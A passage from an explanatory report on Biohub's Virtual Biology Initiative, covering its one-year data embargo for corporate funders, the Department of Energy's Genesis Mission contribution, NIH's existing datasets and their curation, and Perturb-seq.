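The wait could be longer if the year starts only when a whole dataset is complete, because a large experiment produces results in batches over many months. Suppose a company received the first batch in February 2027 and the dataset was finished in October 2027. The first batch would be released in February 2028 if the year started separately for each batch, but in October 2028, 20 months after the company received it, if the year started at completion. Rives has not said publicly which rule applies.

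Outside researchers would be a year behind throughout the programme, because new data would keep arriving. If the company-funded data grew tenfold over five years, or about 58% a year, the public would at any time have about 63% as many of those cells as the companies. If it doubled every year, the public would have half as many. The companies could also use everything that Biohub and the government release, on the same terms as everyone else, and combine it with their private data.

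They could also use the year to file patents. A company that found a promising drug target in the embargoed data could apply for a patent on a treatment before other researchers saw the data. Publishing the data afterward would not block the application. Biohub has not said whether its agreements limit such patents.

Under the usual definition, data are open if anyone may use, change and share them for any purpose. Company-funded data will not meet this definition for the first year but may afterwards, depending on the licence, so "delayed open data" would be an accurate name. Biohub was less careful in its publicity, calling the programme an "open data foundation" at the launch in April. In June, its founders and Rives appeared in No Priors' *Biohub* (2026), a podcast episode subtitled "The Future of Biology is Open-Source". Even on the day of the October announcement, Chan told Reuters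 that Biohub had always treated the work as a "community asset, not just for one group".

### How earlier projects released their data

Biologists have argued about early access since the Human Genome Project, and they have settled it in several ways.

| Project | Main funders | Exclusive period for funders |
|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project, under the Bermuda Principles of 1996 | Governments and the Wellcome Trust | None; release within 24 hours |
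| SNP Consortium, from 1999 | Drug companies and the Wellcome Trust | None |
| HapMap, from 2002 | Mostly governments | None, but users first had to accept a licence |
| UK Biobank's industry-funded sequencing and protein projects, from 2017 | Drug companies, in some cases with public and charitable funders | Roughly six to twelve months; nine for whole genomes |
| Virtual Biology Initiative, company-funded data | Meta, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | One year |

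The Bermuda Principles are the strictest of these. Leaders of the genome project agreed at a meeting in Bermuda that their laboratories would post any assembled stretch of DNA longer than about 1,000 letters within 24 hours. They wanted to prevent laboratories from hoarding results or patenting genes. Biohub would struggle to follow this rule even without commercial funders, because the results of a perturbation experiment, unlike a stretch of DNA, are of little use until researchers have compared treated and untreated cells and checked for errors. That work might justify a delay of weeks or a few months, but not giving some users the finished data a year before others.

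The SNP Consortium is a harder precedent for Biohub to dismiss, because companies paid for most of it. SNPs are places where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter, and researchers use them as markers to trace inherited disease. Ten drug companies contributed about $3 million each, and the Wellcome Trust contributed about $14 million. The consortium found well over a million markers and released them to everyone at regular intervals, without giving its members early access. It filed patent applications only to prevent others from claiming the markers.

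Those companies accepted equal access because they feared that smaller firms would patent the markers and charge for them. They expected to make their profits from drugs, so a free map suited them all. Isomorphic is in a somewhat similar position, since it also hopes to profit from drugs. But Google DeepMind and Meta compete on the quality of their models, and the data go directly into those models. The three are also contributing much more than the drug companies did. An equal split of the $300 million would be $100 million each, over 30 times what each drug company paid in 1999, before adjusting for inflation.

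HapMap, an international survey of common genetic differences, shows how a project can deal with patents without excluding anyone. KEI (2025) reproduces its 2003 licence, which let anyone who registered copy and use the data, even commercially, but restricted the patents they could file. The licence was meant to protect the database until it could enter the public domain, and the project later dropped the registration requirement. The same limits applied to every user, so no funder gained an advantage from them. Biohub could ask its commercial funders to accept a similar limit on patents during the embargo.

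The closest match is UK Biobank, which holds samples and health records from half a million British volunteers. Drug companies have paid to measure the samples in exchange for using the results first. Four companies paid £100 million toward the whole-genome project, half its cost, and had nine months of exclusive use. Those that funded exome sequencing, which reads only the parts of DNA that encode proteins, had six to twelve months, and those that funded the protein measurements had a similar period. In each case, researchers around the world then got access to the data and have used them widely.

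Biohub's year is at the long end of that range, but its terms may be more generous than UK Biobank's in another respect, because it promises a public resource. UK Biobank never releases data on individuals to the general public, because the data describe real people's health. Researchers must apply, pay a fee and describe their project. Biohub should be able to release data on cells grown in a dish without most of those controls.

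### Whether the companies need a head start

According to Axios, as cited by Constantin, Rives defends the arrangement by saying that Biohub must offer "some incentive for commercial players". The delay can work as an incentive only if it puts outsiders at a disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage depends on how quickly a model's accuracy improves with more data, which nobody yet knows. If accuracy improves quickly, a year's head start is valuable to Google DeepMind and harms a university laboratory. If it improves slowly, the delay does little harm, but the companies also get little for their money.

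The main objection is that a year of early access matters much more in AI than it did in genetics. UK Biobank's partners used their nine months to look for links between genes and disease, and others could still find those links when they got the data. AI developers release better models every few months and use each one to plan the next experiments. In November Jaderberg said that Isomorphic was making repeatable scientific advances "every week". If so, it will have about 50 such weeks with a dataset before a competitor can open it. In that time it could train a model, test its predictions in the laboratory, learn from the failures and train another. A rival could later download the same data but would lack those follow-up results, which Isomorphic has no known duty to share.

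The delay matters less for basic research. A scientist who studies how kidney cells control their transporters will probably find the data as useful in 2028 as in 2027. If the measurements would not exist without the embargo, this scientist is better off waiting a year for them.

Biohub may not have needed the companies' money to produce the data. The $60 million a year is about 6% of Biohub's planned annual budget. The full $300 million is 3% of the up to $10 billion more that the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative plans to spend over the next decade, according to Heidi Ledford's *Nature* feature, republished by Portside. The founders could probably have paid the whole amount themselves, but they would have had less for other projects and might have lost the companies' expertise in building models, which may be worth more to Biohub than the cash. Rives also needs terms that will attract drug companies,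 because $1.8 billion will not buy trillions of cells at close to current prices.

Some compromises would keep most of the incentive while harming the public less. Biohub could give university researchers immediate access for non-commercial work and make only rival companies wait. This would be hard to police, since a rival could use a model that a university had trained on the data and published. Alternatively, Biohub could train its own model on the embargoed data and let outsiders query it. It already runs its protein models on its own servers and gives researchers computing credits to use them. Biohub could also release a small random sample of each dataset immediately, so outside scientists could check the data's quality and test companies' claims about their models.

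### The OpenAI Foundation's grants and Anthropic's laboratory

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has taken a different approach to obtaining biological data. On 15 September 2026, it announced more than $125 million in grants to universities and nonprofits. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) argues that some datasets of great public value may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. Rives is trying to solve the same problem by giving companies a reason to pay, whereas the foundation donates the money and wants the results to be "broadly available to researchers".

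Its grants cover a wider range of subjects than Biohub's programme. One recipient, OpenADMET, will measure how small molecules enter the body and spread through it, and will run competitions in which AI developers predict results they have not seen. The measurements would complement a virtual cell, since a drug that has the right effect on a liver cell is useless if it never reaches the liver. A group at the University of North Carolina will study hundreds of tumours to find which targets appear on the cells' surface and how strongly patients' immune systems react to them. The group aims to improve personalised cancer vaccines.

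A third project, CTD Commons, will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed or abandoned drugs. These files contain animal tests, manufacturing details and letters from regulators, and only a small part of this material appears in scientific papers. Companies have kept the data private, sometimes for decades, which is much worse than a one-year embargo with a guaranteed release.

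The foundation's grants show that money connected to an AI company can pay for public data without giving the donor a head start. But the foundation is a charity, so its gifts are more comparable to Biohub's own $500 million, and Meta and Google DeepMind might not have paid on the same terms. The foundation also has some self-interest, because OpenAI sells AI models to scientists and better public data would make those models more useful, though OpenAI's competitors could use the data too.

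Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has set up a laboratory. According to Science and Technology Daily, which cites foreign press reports, the laboratory is in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Anthropic hopes to use AI to explore diseases that established drug companies have rarely tackled. Anthropic had no clinical trials under way in October. A company with its own laboratory can choose its experiments and test a model's predictions without waiting for partners to agree, but it bears the full cost. It can also keep the results private for as long as it likes.

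If Biohub had refused to give its funders any period of exclusive use of the data, they might have built their own laboratories and never published the measurements they made there. Alphabet could easily afford a laboratory, and Isomorphic has just raised $5 billion, partly to move further into disease biology. Meta is less likely to have built one because it gave up its protein team in 2023, so the case for giving it a year of exclusive use is weaker than the case for Alphabet's companies.

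## The Department of Energy's share

The Department of Energy supplies the only large sum of future public money in the Virtual Biology Initiative, more than $500 million over five years. Its reasons for paying for cell data are less obvious than the companies' commercial ones, since most of its budget goes to nuclear weapons, energy and the clean-up of old nuclear sites. But it has funded biology throughout its history.

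### Why an energy department studies biology

The Department of Energy's work on DNA grew out of research on radiation. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the wartime atomic bomb programme in 1947, needed to know how radiation harms people, which it does partly by damaging DNA. The department inherited this research when Congress created it in 1977. In December 1984 it helped sponsor a meeting in Alta, Utah, where geneticists discussed whether they could detect new mutations in the children of people who had survived the bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Such mutations would be so rare that finding them would require comparing far more DNA than anyone could then read.

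Charles DeLisi, who ran the department's health research, proposed in 1986 that it sequence the whole human genome. Some biologists objected that the project belonged at NIH, and others that it would take money from ordinary grants. The two agencies agreed in 1988 to share the work, and the Human Genome Project formally began in 1990. The department's laboratories sequenced chromosomes 5, 16 and 19, about a tenth of the genome. They had engineers, computers and experience of large technical projects, which few university biology departments could match. Much the same argument supports the department's role in Biohub's programme.

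Since then the department has largely left human biology to NIH. Dorothy Koch, who heads its biology programme, writes in *Biological and Environmental Research* (2026) that the programme aims to find out how plants and microbes respond to their surroundings and to redesign them for energy and industry. In its 2027 budget request, the department already describes the programme's mission as "a predictive understanding of complex biological and earth systems". But the organisms it tries to predict are mostly bacteria, fungi and crops, which affects how useful its facilities will be to Biohub.

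### A batch of kidney cells in the national laboratories

Several of the facilities that Biohub named in October are user facilities, where outside scientists can apply to work, usually at no charge if they publish their results. The department has not published a plan for combining these facilities in Biohub's programme, but a hypothetical batch of cells shows what each could add. Suppose researchers want to know what happens when they switch off HNF4A in kidney cells, the result that the liver data could not predict.

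They could start in an automated laboratory, where a robot would grow the cells in hundreds of small wells, switch off the gene in half of them and collect samples after six hours, one day and three days. Most later measurements destroy the cells, so each instrument needs its own share of the batch. The robot treats every well alike, which makes it safer to compare the shares.

The department's existing robots mostly handle microbes. In December 2025, it commissioned an automated system in Washington state for microbes that live without oxygen, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Breakthrough AI-Driven Biotechnology Platform at PNNL* (2025). Human kidney cells would need different equipment. The OPAL project, described in Berkeley Lab's *Foundational AI Models to Accelerate Biological Discovery* (2026), combines robots with AI models and shared data platforms,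 and its team hopes that AI agents will eventually manage whole investigations. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026) reports that a further $30 million over three years will go to four robotics testbeds. These are useful beginnings, but $30 million is small next to $500 million.

The next step would be at the Joint Genome Institute in Berkeley, California, which reads DNA and RNA. It could confirm from the DNA that the gene was disabled, then count the RNA copies of every other gene. If the count for the kidney transporter fell from 12 to 3, that would fill the gap in the earlier table. This request from the department would also be unusual because, although the institute grew out of the Human Genome Project, an archived page of the department's Genomic Science program describes it as a leader in sequencing microbes, microbial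 communities and plants.

Another share of the cells would go to the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory (EMSL) in Richland, Washington. Its mass spectrometers can break proteins into fragments and weigh them, so researchers can identify the proteins in the cells and estimate how much of each there was. A day after the gene was switched off, the transporter's RNA might have fallen by three-quarters while the amount of protein had hardly changed, because cells often break down proteins more slowly than RNA. A model trained only on RNA would wrongly predict that the kidney cell had already stopped recovering nutrients.

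Cryo-electron tomography, which uses electron microscopes, would add images of the physical structure of some of the cells, including their membranes and larger molecular machines. The images might show that the treated cells had changed shape.

X-rays and neutrons would help researchers explain the result at the scale of atoms. They would usually first purify the HNF4A protein, attach it to a short piece of DNA and grow crystals of the pair. Accelerators at several national laboratories produce intense X-ray beams, and the way a crystal scatters them shows where its atoms are. This could show why the DNA change behind some cases of haemophilia makes the protein bind less tightly.

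Ordinary hydrogen and deuterium, its heavier form, scatter neutrons differently. By adjusting the mix of ordinary and heavy water around the molecules, researchers can make the DNA blend into the background and see the shape of the protein alone, or the reverse.

All these readings would then go to a supercomputer. The department's exascale machines, which include Frontier in Tennessee and Aurora in Illinois, can each perform at least a billion billion calculations a second. A model trained there could combine the RNA, protein and image data, predict which gene to disable next, and send the choice back to the robot. A timeline from the Department of Energy (2026) includes successors to both machines, so computing is unlikely to delay the project.

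Measurement is a more serious constraint. Robots and sequencing machines can process thousands of perturbations, while determining the structure of one difficult protein may take months. Most of the training data would therefore come from the first two steps, and the X-ray and neutron work would explain a few important cases.

Ordinary access is also small in scale. The FICUS program lets scientists use EMSL and the Joint Genome Institute through one application, in which they can also request a neutron instrument. EMSL's *Six Researchers Selected to Conduct FICUS Program Projects* lists only six lead scientists for the 2026 round. A dataset of billions of cells would need a large, continuing share of the facilities' time, and existing users might have to wait longer.

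The announcement also does not specify which cells the department will measure. Biohub describes the department's contribution as "fundamental cell research", which could include work on bacteria, yeast and plants. All cells share some basic machinery, and tools developed for one organism can often be adapted to another. But bacteria have neither the HNF4A gene nor kidneys. If the department spent most of the money on microbes, it could keep its pledge and still add little to a model of human disease.

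### The Genesis Mission

The department contributes through the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM, directs the mission, which aims to double American scientific productivity within a decade. It is building a platform that connects supercomputers, laboratory facilities, AI systems and datasets (Department of Energy, *The Genesis Mission*, 2025).

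The Department of Energy controls only part of the $5 billion often given as the Genesis Mission's budget. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) attributes the sum to more than 15 federal agencies, whose contributions include datasets and research facilities as well as awards. Skinner's report that the department's 278 July awards were worth up to $5 billion therefore seems to have combined two separate announcements. The American Institute of Physics, which covers American science policy, reported in July that Gil had announced more than $250 million for the awards from the department's budget. Companies' contributions are separate and may not be cash. Google, for example, offered $40 million in AI use and cloud credits.

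The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reports that universities led 168 of the 278 projects in the July awards and national laboratories led 87, with companies and nonprofits leading the rest. The largest was a three-year, $60 million project on nuclear energy. The department warned that selection was "not a commitment" to provide funding, because it could still cancel negotiations.

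In October the total reached 297 projects. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), the new projects included 12 larger awards worth $159 million in total. A team at the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, mainly to help engineer crops and microbes, and another at the University of Washington will design enzymes. Both projects could help scientists understand cells better, though neither measures how a human cell responds to a disabled gene.

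These 12 projects average about $13 million, so the $500 million pledged to Biohub's programme would pay for nearly 40 of them. At $100 million a year, the department would spend five times as much on the cell programme as on its largest July project. It seems unlikely to find that much through ordinary project awards alone, and the total probably includes the cost of running facilities.

The programme fits the mission's "Predicting Living Systems" challenge, which is also part of NIH's Bio Genesis Mission. Five departments and agencies are to combine biological datasets, AI models and automated laboratories, and connect genes and proteins to the behaviour of whole organisms. The White House intends the results to serve health, energy and agriculture. This scope gives the department a good reason to join Biohub, but also allows work on crops and industrial microbes.

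### How firm the pledge is

The department, NIH and Biohub have signed a memorandum of understanding, according to EcoPortal's *El DOE articula esfuerzos con laboratorios nacionales para producir modelos predictivos* (2026). Federal agencies use such memoranda to agree on roles, normally with a clause saying that the memorandum itself does not commit any money. EcoPortal says the $500 million will build computing infrastructure. Biohub, which is a better source because it is a party to the agreement, says the money will also cover data collection, laboratory measurement and imaging.

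Neither account specifies which part of the department's budget will fund the work, or how much of the work would have gone ahead anyway. Unlike NIH, the department "will invest" its share in future work, but it can do this by assigning scientists, instrument time and computer time that it already pays for. Frontier and the Joint Genome Institute have running costs whether or not they work on virtual cells. The pledge therefore probably combines some new research with a good deal of existing capacity redirected to this project.

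This would still help Biohub, because a day on an X-ray beam is valuable even if taxpayers built the accelerator years ago. But another scientist would have to give up that day, so the initiative would add less to biology as a whole than the headline suggests. If the department's entire share came from existing budgets, the additional resources first announced in October would fall from about $800 million to the companies' $300 million.

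The five-year promise also depends on Congress, which normally funds the department one year at a time. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. Congress had not passed a 2027 budget for the mission by late November, and a temporary law that keeps spending at 2026 levels expires on 11 December 2026.

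AIP's *The Week of May 25, 2026* (2026) reported that the House spending bill would raise the budget of the department's Office of Science by 1%, while the president asked for a 15% cut. A Senate draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices in 2027. Biohub's programme would use more than a fifth of that if the whole $100 million a year came from it. The programme would also compete with hundreds of other projects and with the partnership described in the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*.

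Gil told Wilkinson that the mission is "a decade-long endeavor" and cannot reach its intended scale without Congress. A new president will take office in January 2029, less than halfway through the five years, and could choose other priorities. The department can carry out its current pledge only if several later budgets allow it.

There is also no sign that Biohub will receive any of the money. According to Biohub's announcement, the department will do its work in the national laboratories, and Biohub will contribute AI models, tools and data. A user facility can help an outside group without paying it, so the arrangement could work without a transfer of money. Any grant from the department to Biohub should appear in the federal government's public spending database.

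### Complaints that Genesis takes money from other research

Scientists worried almost from the start about the mission's effect on other research. In late 2025, the journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that the Office of Science, which had $8.2 billion a year and supported research from biofuels to particle physics, could shrink as the department turned to AI. "We can’t abandon the rest of science," one longtime observer told Cho anonymously. By April 2026, the agencies leading the mission were facing significant budget cuts, according to Liu (2026) in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

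David Almeida (2026) made a more specific accusation that month on the blog of Granted, which sells grant-writing software. Almeida wrote that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories had learned in March that their programme budgets would fall by about a third for 2026. Congress had kept the Office of Science's funding roughly level, but the department had moved money internally to Genesis. A software company's blog is weak evidence for such a large cut, and the figure needs confirmation from the department's accounts.

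In an AIP interview published on 20 November, Gil "pushed back on reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis", according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Three days later, Wilkinson quoted him as saying that the mission was "limited by funding". A shortage of money wouldn't settle the dispute, because it would give the mission more reason to draw on other programmes.

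Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as diversion. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) describes the department's first large Genesis investment, which totaled more than $320 million and drew on a 2025 tax law and other appropriations. The money from the tax law did not necessarily come from existing grants. With the rest, the department could keep a field's total budget unchanged but give more of it to AI projects. Gil could then say that the field had lost nothing, but a physicist whose experiment lost its grant would reasonably disagree.

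The same could happen in biology. Congress gave the department's biological and environmental programme about $900 million in 2024, and some of that pays for climate research. If the programme had to spend $100 million a year on human cells without a larger budget, much of that money would probably come from research on plants and microbes. The department could avoid this by asking Congress for a separate sum for the work with Biohub, which would also show how much of the $500 million is new.

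## The National Institutes of Health's share

NIH is contributing existing datasets and coordination, so its $500 million, unlike the Department of Energy's, is entirely past spending.

Biohub's release is less clear than NIH's that NIH's contribution comes from past spending. Biohub first says that the partners "are investing" the whole $1.8 billion, and only later explains that NIH's datasets came from "prior federal investment". NIH mentions its "extensive investments in biomedical research" as a foundation for the work and does not claim to be investing anything new.

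Biohub has not explained how it arrived at $500 million. The sum is only about 1% of what NIH spends in a year, and NIH has been paying for biological data for decades, so someone must have counted only the datasets that seemed relevant. Neither organisation has published a list of them. Biohub used the word "federal", so other agencies may have paid for some of the datasets.

### Why NIH writes "SI"

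NIH's "SI-ready" data and Biohub's "AI-ready" data are the same thing. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" on 29 September, eight days before the announcement. Federal agencies now have to write "super intelligence" in their public communications, but Biohub does not have to because it is a private organisation.

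Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order instead adopts the much broader existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A modest program that predicts RNA counts in kidney cells would qualify. NIH's wording is therefore not evidence that it expects a more powerful kind of model than Biohub does.

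### The Bio Genesis Mission

NIH takes part through the Bio Genesis Mission, its branch of the Genesis Mission. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya launched the branch on 22 July 2026 with NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026). He set a goal of halving, within ten years, the time a scientific discovery takes to reach the people who need it. NIH's *Bio Genesis Mission* web page gives the goal as doubling the pace of innovation "within the next five to 10 years". The two goals are equivalent, but the web page's deadline could be as early as five years.

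Neither version gives a starting figure, so it will be hard to tell whether NIH has succeeded. Researchers often quote 17 years as the typical gap between a finding and its routine use in medicine. Even if NIH met its target and halved that to eight and a half years, a discovery made in 2030 would not reach patients until about 2038. A virtual cell could shorten only part of the wait. It might help scientists choose a drug target sooner, but clinical trials usually take six years or more.

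The mission covers six challenges, including childhood cancer, chronic disease, biological threats and the prediction of living systems. Bhattacharya said that more than $1.2 billion of NIH's funding for the 2026 and 2027 budget years was "aligned" with them. That could include many grants NIH would have made anyway. Some of the 2026 money may also be part of Biohub's $500 million, because NIH had already committed it by October. Bhattacharya also promised new funding calls. He conceded that people have heard promises of faster discovery through AI before and are right to be sceptical.

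### What the collections hold

The October releases refer to the repositories of the National Library of Medicine and its National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), and to the Common Fund, which pays for projects that span several of NIH's 27 institutes and centres. They do not name any individual dataset.

Two NCBI archives are the most obvious candidates. The Gene Expression Omnibus holds measurements of gene activity from well over 100,000 studies, which scientists usually deposit when they publish. The Sequence Read Archive holds the raw output of sequencing machines. Together they contain many perturbation experiments, but each laboratory described its work in its own way.

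The Common Fund's data are better organised. In *The Common Fund Data Ecosystem (CFDE)*, Jurgens, Bueckle and colleagues (2026) describe a system that links 18 programmes. In March 2026 it gave access to 10.2 million files and 2.1 million biological samples from 16 of those programmes. Several programmes, such as those on nutrition and on pain after surgery, have little to do with predicting a cell's response. The table lists the programmes more likely to contribute.

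| Programme | What it holds | What a virtual cell model could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Human BioMolecular Atlas Program (HuBMAP) | Measurements of mainly healthy tissue from 29 kinds of organ | How untreated cells differ, and where they sit in a tissue |
| Library of Integrated Network-based Cellular Signatures (LINCS) | Gene activity in cultured cells after researchers added a drug or altered a gene | Responses to perturbations |
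| Genotype-Tissue Expression (GTEx) | Gene activity in dozens of tissues from deceased donors | How gene use varies between tissues and people |
| 4D Nucleome | How DNA folds inside the cell nucleus | Which genes transcription factors can reach |
| Cellular Senescence Network (SenNet) | Tissue containing cells that have permanently stopped dividing | How cells change with age |
| Bridge2AI | Datasets designed for AI, including maps of proteins inside cells | How proteins work together |

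LINCS, with more than a million readings, is the closest match to Biohub's aim, but its main method has serious limits. It measured only about 1,000 genes directly and estimated many of the others from those. It also averaged over all the cells in a well. The NIH Common Fund's *Common Fund Sitemap* does not list LINCS or GTEx among its current programmes, so neither collection is likely to grow much.

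### Making an old dataset AI-ready

Suppose that in 2017 a laboratory switched off HNF4A in kidney cells and deposited the results in a public archive. A model developer who wanted to combine them with other data would start with the gene names. The laboratory may have listed HNF4A under one of its other names, such as HNF4, TCF14 or NR2A1. Spreadsheet software may also have corrupted other gene names, since it used to turn SEPT2 into the date 2 September. A curator replaces every name with a permanent identifier.

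Curators also match each cell type label to an ontology, a standard list of terms that records how they relate to one another. Jurgens and colleagues describe an anatomical atlas that lists more than 1,300 cell types in over 30 organs. A program can easily translate one synonym into another, but if the laboratory wrote only "kidney cells", someone has to work out the precise types from the genes each cell was using. HuBMAP does this by comparing cells with a labelled reference. *HuBMAP Data Portal* (Turner, Smits and colleagues, 2026) reports such labels for 165 of HuBMAP's 9,316 datasets, all from the heart, lung or kidney.

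The next job is to recover missing descriptions of the experiment. Training a model requires a record of which cells were treated, how the laboratory disabled the gene, and how many hours later it collected the cells. These details may be in the published article, in a supplementary file or only in a former student's notebook. The data can sometimes reveal a missing detail. For example, RNA from genes on the Y chromosome shows that a donor was male. But if nobody recorded which wells held untreated cells, the experiment may be useless for training.

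Such details are much easier to record at the start. Jurgens and colleagues describe a Common Fund pain study that kept its own records in the shared format, which left far less to convert when it submitted its data.

The counts may also need recalculating. A sequencing machine produces short fragments called reads, and software assigns each one to a gene. Two programs can produce different counts from the same reads, for example because only one includes fragments of unfinished RNA. Running every laboratory's raw reads through one program with the same settings solves this, as HuBMAP does for much of its data. Recalculation is impossible if a laboratory kept only its final table. Reads from human donors also reveal parts of their DNA, so archives often restrict access to them.

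NIH has done only some of this work. The Common Fund's shared format covers basic facts such as the organ, the disease and the type of measurement. This helps a scientist find data, but it does not make two sets of counts comparable. Four programmes have added a newer format for AI developers to some of their datasets. Jurgens and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not yet have a common practice for other parts of AI-readiness, such as recording where data came from and which uses are unsuitable.

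### Two laboratories, one kind of cell

A model trained on perfectly labelled data can still make errors, because laboratories use different instruments and chemicals and wait different lengths of time before processing tissue. These practices can create batch effects, which are differences between datasets that don't come from biology.

Suppose laboratories A and B both measure untreated kidney cells of the same type. B's instrument detects half as much actin RNA as A's and a quarter as much RNA from the kidney transporter gene. B also measures cells with HNF4A switched off. These invented figures are averages over many cells, so they don't have to be whole numbers.

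| Cells | Transporter | Actin |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A, untreated | 12 | 38 |
| Laboratory B, untreated | 3 | 19 |
| Laboratory B, HNF4A off | 0.75 | 19 |

A model trained on the first two rows might classify the cells as two kinds of kidney cell. To prevent this, a researcher can use the untreated cells to calculate a correction for each gene. Multiplying B's transporter counts by 4 and its actin counts by 2 makes the untreated cells match. The same correction turns the 0.75 into 3, so on A's scale, switching off HNF4A reduces the transporter count from 12 to 3, which is the true effect.

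Now suppose B never measured untreated cells. The researcher has a count of 12 from A and 0.75 from B, a 16-fold difference:

observed difference = instrument effect × biological effect

The correct factors are 4 × 4, but 2 × 8 and 16 × 1 also give 16, and the data cannot show which is right. A correction that assumes the two laboratories' cells should look alike would multiply B's count by 16, giving 12, and remove the effect of switching off HNF4A. Making no correction would make the effect look four times as large as it is.

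Practical methods are more careful, but they can fail in the same way. Many match the most similar cells in two datasets, treat them as the same type in the same state, and adjust one dataset until the matched cells line up. If one laboratory had only healthy kidneys and the other only diseased ones, the method could merge the two groups and remove the signs of disease from the data.

The best protection is for every laboratory to measure its own untreated cells. B can then compare 0.75 with 3 and find a fall of three-quarters without using A's data. Biohub can require these controls in new experiments but cannot add them to an experiment from 2017. For old datasets without them, it would be safer to publish the uncorrected counts with a warning than to correct them and hide the uncertainty.

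### What the old data are worth

The $500 million spent on the data is a poor guide to their present value. Sequencing has become much cheaper, so a laboratory could now repeat some older work on cultured cells for a fraction of the original price and measure more genes. Donated human tissue, such as the organ samples from HuBMAP's 501 donors, would be harder for a company to collect again.

Most of these data describe unperturbed cells, which limits what a model can learn from them about cause and effect. HuBMAP was meant to be a reference for healthy tissue, and GTEx did not perturb its donors' cells either. The collections also cover organs more broadly than they cover people. Turner and colleagues note that HuBMAP's donors reflect the tissue that was available and do not represent the population.

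Much of the material is already public. Anyone may reuse HuBMAP's published datasets if they credit the source, so Google DeepMind did not need to wait for NIH to join Biohub before training on them. The partnership helps mainly by standardising the data, and the perturbation experiments scattered across NCBI's archives would probably gain the most. Together they cover more kinds of cells and treatments than one laboratory could afford to test, but they are the hardest to combine. If curators have limited time, they should start with these experiments and leave the well-organised atlases until later.

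The curators will need funding. In a document on Genesis and NIH, the Office of Rep. Harder, a California Democrat, cautions that adding NIH's datasets to the Genesis platform may require extra money as well as privacy safeguards. One possible source is a grant call for linking Common Fund data with outside resources. NIH's *Forecast* of the call lists $5 million, 1% of the sum that Biohub attributes to the old data. Applications are due in May 2027, only about five months before Rives expects the initiative's first dataset.

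### Whether the databases will last

NIH's contribution will be useful only while someone maintains it. NCBI is a permanent part of NIH, so its archives depend on the annual federal budget but do not have to compete for grants, as many specialist databases do. Imker (2025), in *Sustainability during instability*, interviewed people at nine long-lived biological databases that had received federal support, including OMIM, a widely used catalogue of human genes and inherited diseases. The change in American science funding had already brought abrupt cuts, stiffer competition for grants, and demands that took staff time away from the databases. The interviewees also expected to lose expert staff and feared that access to data would become harder.

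Nine databases are too few to show how common these problems are, and the people who run them have a reason to stress the danger. But the Common Fund's data centres face a similar difficulty. NIH limits its support for each centre to ten years under the shared data system. The system's current phase ends in 2027, about four years before Biohub's programme does. HuBMAP's eight years of funding were due to end in 2026.

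Demand for the Common Fund's data is growing. Jurgens and colleagues report that daily visits to its websites rose from about 2,000 in 2024 to about 7,000 in 2025, though AI systems may account for much of the increase. Access is free, so the additional visits don't bring in more money.

If a database loses its staff, the files may survive, but nobody will update the gene names or correct mistakes. GlyGen, a Common Fund database on the sugars that cells attach to proteins, has prepared for this by recording every step of its data processing in a form that software can read, so that another group could take over. Biohub could ask for similar records from every database it includes, and keep its own copies of any databases whose licences allow it.

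## What will be measured, and how many cells it takes

NIH's collections mostly describe cells at rest, so most records of how cells respond will have to come from new experiments. The Virtual Biology Initiative will probably rely on five methods. Biohub presents the advanced microscopes as its own investment, but in its announcements it mentions the large genetic screens mainly as a speciality of the Broad Institute.

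| Method | What it records | State of the cells | Who has named it for the initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb-seq | RNA counts in cells with an altered gene | Dead and separated | Biohub, describing the Broad Institute |
| Image-based pooled screens | Shape and a few stained molecules in cells with an altered gene | Alive or dead during imaging, dead afterwards | Biohub, describing the Broad Institute |
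| Spatial transcriptomics | RNA counts and their positions in a slice of tissue | Dead but still in place | Rives, and Biohub in describing its partners |
| Cryo-electron tomography | Three-dimensional structure of a tiny part of a cell | Frozen | Biohub, for its own spending |
| Microscopy of living tissue | Movement, shape and a few labelled molecules | Alive | Biohub, for its own spending |

Rives also told Reuters, in the report on KSL, that some of the data would come from screens of how cells respond to changes in their environment. Those changes could involve drugs or nutrients as well as genes.

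### Perturb-seq

In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers alter thousands of genes in one pool of cells, usually one gene per cell, and find out afterwards which cell received which change. They use CRISPR, in which a short piece of RNA called a guide leads a protein to a matching stretch of DNA. In one common version, the protein sits on the gene and blocks the cell from copying it into RNA. Joseph Replogle and colleagues used this version in *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq* (2022), which covered about 10,000 genes in a leukaemia cell line. They preferred blocking a gene to cutting it, because a cell can repair a cut in a way that leaves the gene working. Counting the RNA also shows directly how well a block worked.

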